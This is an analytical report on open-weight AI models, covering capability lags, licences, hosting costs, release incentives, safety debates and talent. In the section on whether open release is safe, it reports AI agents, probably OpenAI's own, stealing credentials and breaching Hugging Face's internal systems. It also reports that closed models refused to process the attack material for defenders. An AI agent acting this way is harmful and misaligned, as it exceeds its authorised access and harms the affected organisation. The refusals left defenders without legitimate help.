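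In October Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, on a version of its index built for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This finding covers only cyber capability, though Tom's Hardware described it as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Z.ai's own results were much more favorable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

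The nine-month figure is a projection that Tom's Hardware published in late November without naming who made it or showing a calculation. It estimates how the American rule on rented chips and the defences against distillation might affect Chinese developers. The figure is not implausible, because on Epoch's daily count a six-month lag becomes nine months if three months pass without a better open model, and Z.ai's next flagship could reportedly be delayed until 2027. But other developers also release open models, and one strong release would shorten the lag immediately.

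Leaving out projections and developers' own claims, the measured lags are:

| Tester | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| CAISI | Five subject areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
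| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 months; 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4 Pro | Almost 7 months; at least 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

### Why the same model gets different lags

GLM-5.2 has lags of four, six and almost seven months in this table, and yaroslavvb gets 3.4 months for it from the Artificial Analysis index. The model did not change, so the differences must come from the tests.

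Tuning for public benchmarks is one likely cause, and test questions can also end up in the training data. CAISI's software engineering results suggest how much this matters. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Training for the test may not explain the whole difference, because PortBench may also be harder in ways that expose a weaker model. *How far behind are open models* compares lags on separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect.

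Task length matters too. A model that makes occasional mistakes can still answer many short questions correctly, but in a chain of 32 steps one mistake can end the attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The pattern also appears outside cyber attacks. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* relays Mozilla's finding that open models match closed ones on coding and general knowledge, yet the best open model scored 67.9% against GPT-5.5's 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of agents.

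The test set-up can make the measured lag longer or shorter. Researchers who use an outside company to host an open model may get a degraded version, which would make the lag look longer. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, the open models still matched the same closed models.

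CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for a government assessing what capabilities exist. The public gets these models with safeguards on, so for cyber work that a closed model refuses, an open model can be more useful even if it is months behind.

The usual method measures the lag from a closed model's public release, which leaves out the time between finishing the model and releasing it. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release, the measured lag is four months, but the open developer is seven months behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this method makes Chinese laboratories look closer than they are, because they keep improving their models while American laboratories spend months testing theirs before release. Four months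 is still the correct figure for customers, who can't use an unreleased model.

### Why a 3% gap can also be an eight-month lag

Some of the most widely reported comparisons express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead over China at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Only weeks later, CAISI found a lag of eight months. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the gap had shrunk to 3% from 15% early in the year. The analysis used LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model 83.4.

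Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because a percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. With that ratio, if the weaker model gets 97% on an easy test, the stronger one would get 99.8%, a difference that looks trivial. If the weaker model gets 50% on a harder test, the stronger one would get 93%.

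A gap in points can also change because the index has changed. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of an updated Mozilla report, gives Kimi K3 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index in the summer, four behind Claude Opus 5. In November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and was 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. The newer Kimi model is unlikely to be ten points worse than the old one. The closed models had improved, but Artificial Analysis had also revised its method in between, so the two gaps are not comparable.

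### What a lag is worth

In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science expects frontier development to stay highly concentrated up to 2030, while capabilities behind the frontier become commodities and widely available models are built into more and more products. If so, a lag of a few months matters a great deal in a race between developers but hardly at all for adoption.

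The insurer with the claims-handling tool is a good test of the second half of that view. Suppose the tool needs a model as good as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. By CAISI's measurement, an open model that good arrived in June 2026. If the insurer spent a year building and checking the tool, it could have started with the closed model and switched to the open one before serving any customers. Switching might also have saved money. At advertised prices, each run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2.

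One objection to this view is that the same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete in about half of attempts. The length of these tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, an open model four months behind on this measure would manage tasks of about five hours when the leader managed 12. If the length doubled only once a year, an open model with the same lag would manage tasks of nine and a half hours.

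That difference is large for two developers that use their own models to do research, and the objection is sound. Faster progress could also help the followers in one respect. Interconnects points out that if improving a model comes to depend on data from its users, laboratories that release sooner will collect that data sooner.

The objection mostly fails for the insurer. If the lag stays at six months, an open model good enough for claims handling arrives six months after the closed one, however fast the frontier is moving by then. The objection applies to buyers whose needs rise with the frontier, such as a software company whose competitors all use the best coding model. Even they may lose little by using an open model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

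Cyber defence involves both a fixed capability threshold and an opponent. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that ability gains little from a better model. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before the same capability spreads without safeguards. How much time they need depends on their systems. A browser maker that can ship an update within weeks could use a four-month lead well, but a hospital that needs a year to replace old software would still be exposed if the lag were nine months.

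## Checking who can run an open model and whether releases will continue

Anyone can download an open-weight model, though the licence may forbid some uses. Running a large one takes a server with several advanced chips, so most users rent open models from hosting companies. Users will get the next good open model only if a developer chooses to release it openly, and several developers tightened their terms in 2026.

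### What a release contains

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that open source traditionally includes the code, data and methods needed to rebuild a work from scratch. Most "open" AI releases leave some of these out. A release may include:

- Weights. These can be for a finished model or only for a base model, which has learned from text but has not yet learned to hold a conversation. In November 2026 Baidu released only the base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, as CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* reported.
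- Code. With Kimi K3, Moonshot also published parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.
- Data. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that Nvidia releases most of the training data for its Nemotron models. Xiaomi published some of the training environments for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is rare for a model that large.
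- A licence, which sets out what people may do with the rest.

DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, license their models on very different terms. DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model under the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, host or sell the model. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October under its own licence. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that companies may use the model commercially and train it further, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. An insurer could therefore run either model on its own servers to process claims, but a start-up that wanted to sell access to Mistral Large 4 would need Mistral's permission.

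Moonshot and Meta apply a similar restriction only to larger companies. Willison (2026) quotes the licence for Kimi K3, which requires a hosting business to have an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue over 12 months. The threshold counts all revenue, so it covers every big cloud company, even one that earns little from Kimi. Meta set the same threshold for its Muse Spark Open model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*.

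Licences mainly restrict companies that have customers and assets to lose, and do little to stop someone willing to break them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

### How many chips it takes

To run a model at a useful speed, a server has to hold all the weights in its chips' memory. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, which means it is divided into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Only about 52 billion parameters are active at a time, which reduces the calculation needed. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory.

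The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At one byte each, the weights take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). Storing them at a lower precision of half a byte each halves that to 525 GB, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table shows the fewest Nvidia H100 chips (80 GB of memory each) or H200 chips (141 GB each) that can hold the weights. The prices are based on the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed for training.

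| Storage | Chips needed | Memory left over | Price per hour | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte | 14 H100s | 70 GB | $21–$42 | $184,000–$368,000 |
| One byte | 8 H200s | 78 GB | $12–$24 | $105,000–$210,000 |
| Half a byte | 7 H100s | 35 GB | $10.50–$21 | $92,000–$184,000 |
| Half a byte | 4 H200s | 39 GB | $6–$12 | $53,000–$105,000 |

The leftover memory has to hold intermediate results for every request in progress, and long documents and many simultaneous users fill it quickly. Servers commonly hold eight chips, so a practical choice is eight H100s with the weights stored at half a byte each. This leaves 115 GB for requests and costs $105,000 to $210,000 a year. H200s probably cost more to rent than H100s, and prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so the upper ends of these ranges are safer estimates.

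Published requirements for other models follow the same arithmetic. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Ergo needs four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips at about half a byte per parameter, eight at one byte and 16 at two bytes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download, or slightly more than half a byte per parameter. CafeF says it needs a server with about eight Nvidia chips. Each chip would need at least 195 GB of memory, which is more than an H100 or H200 has.

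At the other extreme, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. That setup suits a lone developer much better than a company with hundreds of users. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super has only 120 billion parameters, which take up about 60 GB at half a byte each. Brand and Lambert say a powerful laptop can run it.

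A medium-sized company, a hospital group or a well-funded university department can afford to run a trillion-parameter model. Renting the hardware costs about as much as employing one or two engineers, and they would also need at least one engineer to look after the system. An individual or a small charity generally can't afford to do this and would need to use a smaller model.

### Why most users go through a host

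Even organisations that can afford a server often have too little work for it. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. At $12 to $24 an hour, a private server would have to produce 4 million to 8 million output tokens an hour, or about 1,100 to 2,200 a second, day and night, to cost less than Bedrock. An insurer that processes claims only in office hours would need about four times that speed during those hours. Work that involves reading long documents would require fewer output tokens to make the server cheaper, because Amazon also charges for input.

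A host has an advantage because the slowest part of generating text is often reading the weights from memory. A chip can read them once for many simultaneous requests, so each request costs less as more customers arrive.

Hosts control prices and customers, as operators usually do, and they also choose how far to compress a model and when to stop offering it. They can see what users send unless they design the service to prevent it. On Bedrock, Amazon promises not to store prompts or outputs from Ergo.

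Customers of a closed model are in much the same position, except that a customer using an open model may be able to switch to another host. Mint lists seven services that offer Muse Spark Open through an API, including Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI. One of the seven, OpenRouter, passes requests on to other hosts.

Competition between hosts doesn't always bring prices down. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter in July, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot's licence may be part of the reason, because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, which can ask for a share of the revenue. The hosts may also have had similar costs, and the terms of any agreements aren't public.

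Licence terms for companies that host a model matter most to users who can't run it themselves. If a host raises its prices, an MIT licence allows any company with enough chips to offer the same model instead, whereas under Mistral's licence a competing host needs Mistral's permission.

### Who releases the strongest open models

The Government Office for Science wrote in June 2026 that China had become the leader in open-weight AI. Chinese developers were still ahead in December, although Amazon had come close on some tests. The table below comes from Amazon (2026), but its scores are from an independently run leaderboard for AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark for AI agents.

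| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 73.3 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | United States | 49.7 |
| Beam | Reflection | United States | 48.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 45.6 |
| *Claude Opus 5.5 (closed)* | Anthropic | United States | 69.5 |
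| *GPT-6 Astra (closed)* | OpenAI | United States | 68.5 |

On this benchmark the best open models beat two leading closed ones, but on other benchmarks the order reverses. In Amazon's own runs of Terminal-Bench Science, GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9, Kimi K3.1 Pro 35.7 and Ergo 21.3.

The table omits two strong Chinese developers, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model on Artificial Analysis's ranking on 20 October, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on researcher Sebastian Raschka's tracker, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash completed 5.4% of the tasks on GDPx, a set of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. GLM-5.3 completed half that share, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12%.

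Nvidia's open models are mostly smaller and easier to run. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but neither appears in Amazon's comparison.

### How much people use them

The most easily available figures are downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports more than three million models, 18 million developers and 200,000 companies on the site. Özcan and colleagues found that five of its ten most downloaded text generators in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some of the top ten were about 400 times as large as others.

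Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test may download the same small model hundreds of times a day, while a hosting company can download a large one once and serve thousands of customers. Small models are also easier to try, so they rank high in downloads even if companies rely on larger ones.

Services like OpenRouter can count the tokens each model processes, which is closer to actual use. But they count only the requests that pass through them, and their customers are people who want to switch between models. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in such data, and neither does a bank that runs an open model on its own machines. NeuronFeed's headline that open-weight models process a majority of "production tokens" should therefore be checked for whose traffic it covers. Cheap models also attract bulk work, so their share of tokens can be larger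 than their share of spending.

Some use of open models is invisible because it happens inside other products. Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train its Nemotron models. They think it is unclear whether an October US Department of Homeland Security order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement also applies to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. An American agency buying an open model should ask what its developer trained it on.

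### Why companies give models away

A company may release a model to make something else it sells more valuable. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Nvidia is the clearest case, because it sells chips and anyone who runs a free model needs them. Amazon's Ergo is another example, since Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), and sells access to it on its own cloud. This motive should last as long as the company sells the other product, whether or not its model is the best.

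Moonshot seems to publish its models' weights mainly to break into a market that others lead. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own machines. American restrictions on rented chips make that more useful to Moonshot, since other companies can serve the customers it can't. But this motive weakens if a company gets enough chips and customers of its own.

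There is less evidence that releases help with recruitment. Researchers like to do work that others can see and use, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that openness makes a company more attractive to work for. But after two years of publishing its Llama models, Meta still had to offer exceptional pay in 2025 to staff its new laboratory.

A popular open model could also set a standard that other developers build around. Llama did this for a time, but it did little to keep users on Meta's models. Llama.cpp, a program first written to run Llama, now runs many competitors' models, and the leading tools for hosting open models support Ergo as well as Muse Spark Open. Users can therefore usually change models without replacing their other software. The standard may matter more to chip makers. Huawei says its Ascend chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day Moonshot released the weights,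 and each model that works well on Ascend makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia.

Chinese state media approve of open releases. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. This is only slight evidence that government policy causes the releases, because Kimi's developer, Moonshot, also has good commercial reasons for them, and its licence protects its revenue from large hosts. Policy could matter more as a reason to stop. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although open models would reportedly get it automatically.

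### Meta's change of policy

Meta has changed its policy on releasing model weights twice. It began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that Meta could do this because selling access to models was not its business. Llama 4, released in April 2025, fell short of expectations, and a year later Meta kept its successor, Muse Spark, closed. It then released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and an open version of Muse Spark on 15 October. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Zuckerberg argued a few companies should not control advanced AI.

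Zuckerberg may well believe this, but he presumably believed it in April too. Commercial circumstances explain the timing better. When Meta opened Muse Spark, the model was six months old and well behind the best closed ones, so Meta gave up little by releasing it. Meta also changed the licence. Llama's licence required only companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, while the new one covers any host with $20 million in revenue. Meta now seems to care about income from hosting, which it previously said did not matter to it.

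If this reading is right, Meta will keep its strongest model closed whenever it thinks it can sell access, and will release older or smaller models. The reading would be wrong if Meta published the weights of its next flagship on launch day.

### Signs that releases may stop

Other developers have also become more cautious without stopping their releases. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced the company's previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone host the model. The licence for its successor, Mistral Large 4, doesn't let everyone host it, and Mistral offered the model only through its own API for 23 days before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited 10 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

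A wait of a few weeks for a model's weights hardly matters to a buyer. If the wait grew to six months, as it did for Muse Spark, buyers would get models that were already old. A developer releasing only a base model or a smaller version while selling the flagship would be a stronger warning. Tencent announced its Hy4 model in November and promised the weights without giving a date, so it is worth checking whether it releases them.

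At least a dozen companies now release capable open models, so the supply would not end if one stopped. The danger is that several could stop at once for the same reason, such as a Chinese export rule or a loss of computing power. Amazon, Mistral, Meta and Reflection would still offer open models, but buyers would have weaker ones to choose from until those companies caught up with China's Moonshot.

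### Whether open release is safe

The main argument against publishing a powerful model is that the developer can't withdraw it after discovering a dangerous use. Users can also remove the built-in refusals by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on new examples. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard tests don't always detect this.

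Developers have two main technical ways to limit misuse. One is to train the model to refuse malicious requests. Mistral says its new model refuses 96.6% of those about cyber attacks, but fine-tuning can undo refusals. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot left out cybersecurity data when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone wanting to misuse the model would have to teach it the missing skill. But the model still seems to have learned much of it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, the model solved 81% of the problems on a hard cyber test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The restricted version therefore failed twice as often but kept most of the ability.

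Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders study models, gives businesses control over their data and stops a few companies from deciding who may use AI. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter asking the American government not to limit open-weight models unduly, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Many of the named signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, make money by hosting or releasing such models, so the letter is weak evidence for these arguments, though they may still be right.

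An attack on Hugging Face that month provides better evidence. AI agents stole credentials and reached several of the company's internal systems. According to *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development*, Hugging Face completed its investigation with GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines, because other models refused to process material left by the attackers. The article concludes that safety controls hamper defenders while attackers use uncensored models. The case supports the claim about defenders but not the one about attackers, since OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Closed developers could reduce the problem of refusals by giving vetted security teams fuller access.

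Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because later models would be more capable. They are right, but the record is still evidence about the weaker models that have been public for years.

Much of the disagreement depends on what defenders can do in the few months before open models catch up. They can use that time to repair software, but it would help much less against a model that could guide someone through making a new pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare. The case against release is therefore stronger for biological skills than for most cyber skills.

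Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as its demonstrated safety justifies. A developer would first test what the model could do with its safeguards removed. It might then publish the weights of a low-risk model, share a riskier one with vetted researchers and offer the most dangerous only as a monitored service. Mistral already does something similar by giving selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised version of its model.

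The hardest part of tiered release is getting every capable developer to take part. If one company releases a model that a competitor would consider too dangerous to release, the competitor's restraint becomes much less useful. Tiered release could still work if the few developers near the frontier agreed on the same tests, because developers further behind can only release weaker models.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

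Open models still have points of control, though fewer than closed ones. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when it announced the deal, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage, for example by making popular models run fastest on its own chips. It could also see early which models and competing chips developers are trying. After Huang resigned in November, Mint reported doubts about whether Nvidia would keep supporting open models. A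 binding commitment to regulators would protect customers better than one executive's assurance.

The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to Reuters' sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may lead to nothing. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes competition authorities' worries about Nvidia's position before this deal. Britain's authority feared that companies with critical inputs could restrict access to protect themselves from competition, and France's authority worried about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's programming software.

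Hugging Face would be easier to replace than Nvidia's chips. Model weights are ordinary files, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also distribute the weights of Muse Spark Open. Small developers would suffer more if Hugging Face became less neutral, because they depend on the site to be found. A large organisation that relies on an open model can protect itself by keeping its own copy. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on a two-terabyte disk, though the organisation would still need chips to run it.

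## Finding where the skills are and what can replace them

An organisation with enough chips can run an open model that someone else trained, but training a better one takes people who have done similar work before. Few people have that experience, and outsiders have trouble counting them. AI now does much of the engineering at the leading laboratories. This could make inexperience less of an obstacle for newcomers, or it could add to the leaders' advantage.

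### Skills that papers don't pass on

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides frontier research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to keeping a service running. Published papers explain the design of a model fairly well. They are much less help with four other parts of the work:

- Running large training jobs. With thousands of chips in use, some part fails often. Staff have to notice that a run is going wrong, work out whether the hardware, the data or the code is to blame, and restart without losing much progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting.
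- Designing experiments. Nobody can afford to test every idea at full scale, so researchers have to judge which results from small models will hold for large ones. Papers mostly report the ideas that worked, but that judgement also depends on knowing which ones failed.
- Building data and training environments. Someone has to decide what to filter out, and how to stop a model from passing an automatic check without doing the task. Developers usually keep these choices secret.
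- Serving models cheaply. Engineers adapt the software to particular chips and to the mix of requests that customers send, and they learn much of this only by running a busy service.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by doing the work and can't easily write down. It spreads mainly when people change jobs. A team can also learn it from its own mistakes, but that takes time and involves failed runs.

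### Counting the people

Headcount is the easiest measure to find but one of the least useful. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, but that total includes salespeople and lawyers. Pay shows how scarce a skill is, though much of it comes as shares whose value may change. Moves between employers show where researchers prefer to work, but losing one person who knows how to run the largest computing jobs can matter more than losing ten others. Job advertisements show what a company thinks it lacks, but not whether it filled the jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI researchers collected 1,604 advertisements from six Chinese companies and found that the companies were following different strategies.

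The other common method is to trace the careers of people who write research papers. MacroPolo, an American think tank that has since closed, did this for authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those it ranked in the top fifth in 2022, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. People still quote these figures, although they predate the boom that followed ChatGPT and leave out researchers whose employers no longer let them publish.

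More recently, Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tested how far a strong team could be trained inside China. They took the 223 people named on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese frontier developer, and looked up their past employers and universities in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 (55%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just a year.

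In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covers seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged at 53.5%, or 145 of 271. But of the 31 people who had worked on every paper, only ten had purely Chinese careers. On these figures, DeepSeek's core team relied more on experience abroad than its staff as a whole.

The career records probably contain errors. The 2025 study lists a Boston children's hospital among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors, which suggests that the records merge people who share a name. It also counts DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known to have studied and built his companies in China. Such errors credit people with foreign careers they never had, so the true share trained entirely in China is probably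 higher than 53.5%, and the core team may have less foreign experience than it seems to. The errors also weaken the study's claim that researchers brought American know-how back to China.

Some authors also aren't researchers. The paper on DeepSeek-V3 credits 30 people for data annotation and 17 for business and compliance. Zegart and Johnston also use citations to argue that the team was more experienced than press reports suggested. The median author had 249 citations at DeepSeek and 338 on OpenAI's o1 system card. A year later DeepSeek's median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing its recent papers, so citations are a poor measure of the skill a team started with.

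Even with these flaws, the data strongly suggest that a Chinese laboratory does not need American-trained staff to get within months of the frontier. They are less encouraging for smaller countries, because DeepSeek could recruit from Peking University, Tsinghua and the more than 150 institutions linked to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and few countries have a similar range of institutions to recruit from.

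### Whether money and chips are enough

Meta is the best test of whether computing power and money can replace skills, because it had plenty of both. Its frontier laboratory had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its Llama 4 models had disappointed that April. Meta responded by paying about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It also reportedly offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

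The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. In Epoch's table that June, Meta was between five and seven points behind the leader, or four to six months at the recent rate of progress. So Meta was close to the frontier again within about a year. Meta was also adding chips, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the new staff.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues more broadly that only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and that three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, have spent the money without succeeding. It attributes Meta's difficulties to dysfunction and changes of leadership, and Google's to the constraints of its existing products. xAI was losing key staff and had more computing power than it could use, so it rented a data centre to Anthropic.

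The claim is weakest for Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Even the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time, so Google was not far behind on this measure. By November Google's newest model was also only two points behind OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index. Second Thoughts relied partly on an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. Google's problem in the spring was mainly with coding tools, though these matter because they earn a lot of money and speed up research.

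The Arena result is weaker evidence in xAI's favor. Three months later, Epoch's table had no xAI model within ten points of the top. Votes on short answers can miss weaknesses that show up in harder work.

Companies founded by former OpenAI staff are the opposite case, because they start with the skills and then have to raise the money. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is now at the frontier, but it started when training a leading model was far cheaper. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and soon raised $2 billion, but two of her co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Experienced founders can raise money, but they can also lose colleagues quickly.

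A large company can also hire most of a start-up's team and pay the start-up to license its technology, which compensates the investors without a formal takeover. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. Google did the same with Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Google already had a team training frontier models, and Shazeer became a leader of its Gemini project, which has stayed near the frontier. Microsoft was trying to create such a team. It had no model within ten points of the top in Epoch's June table, though its contract with OpenAI limited what it could build itself until late 2025.

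These cases suggest that money and chips are necessary, but a team also has to work well together for some time. An official assessing a new national laboratory should therefore ask how many researchers it has hired and whether its senior staff have trained a large model together.

### How the law moves skills

American companies hire many foreign researchers on H-1B visas. The government issues 85,000 new ones a year under a cap, which demand usually exceeds. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on many new applications. A laboratory that pays researchers millions can easily pay this, but a start-up may not be able to, so the fee favours the companies that already lead.

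Easier visas might not keep everyone. Thirteen DeepSeek researchers had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them left. The Hoover Institution found that the length of a researcher's stay did not predict whether they remained. But the group is small and includes only people who later worked with DeepSeek, so we can't tell from it how many Chinese researchers settle in America.

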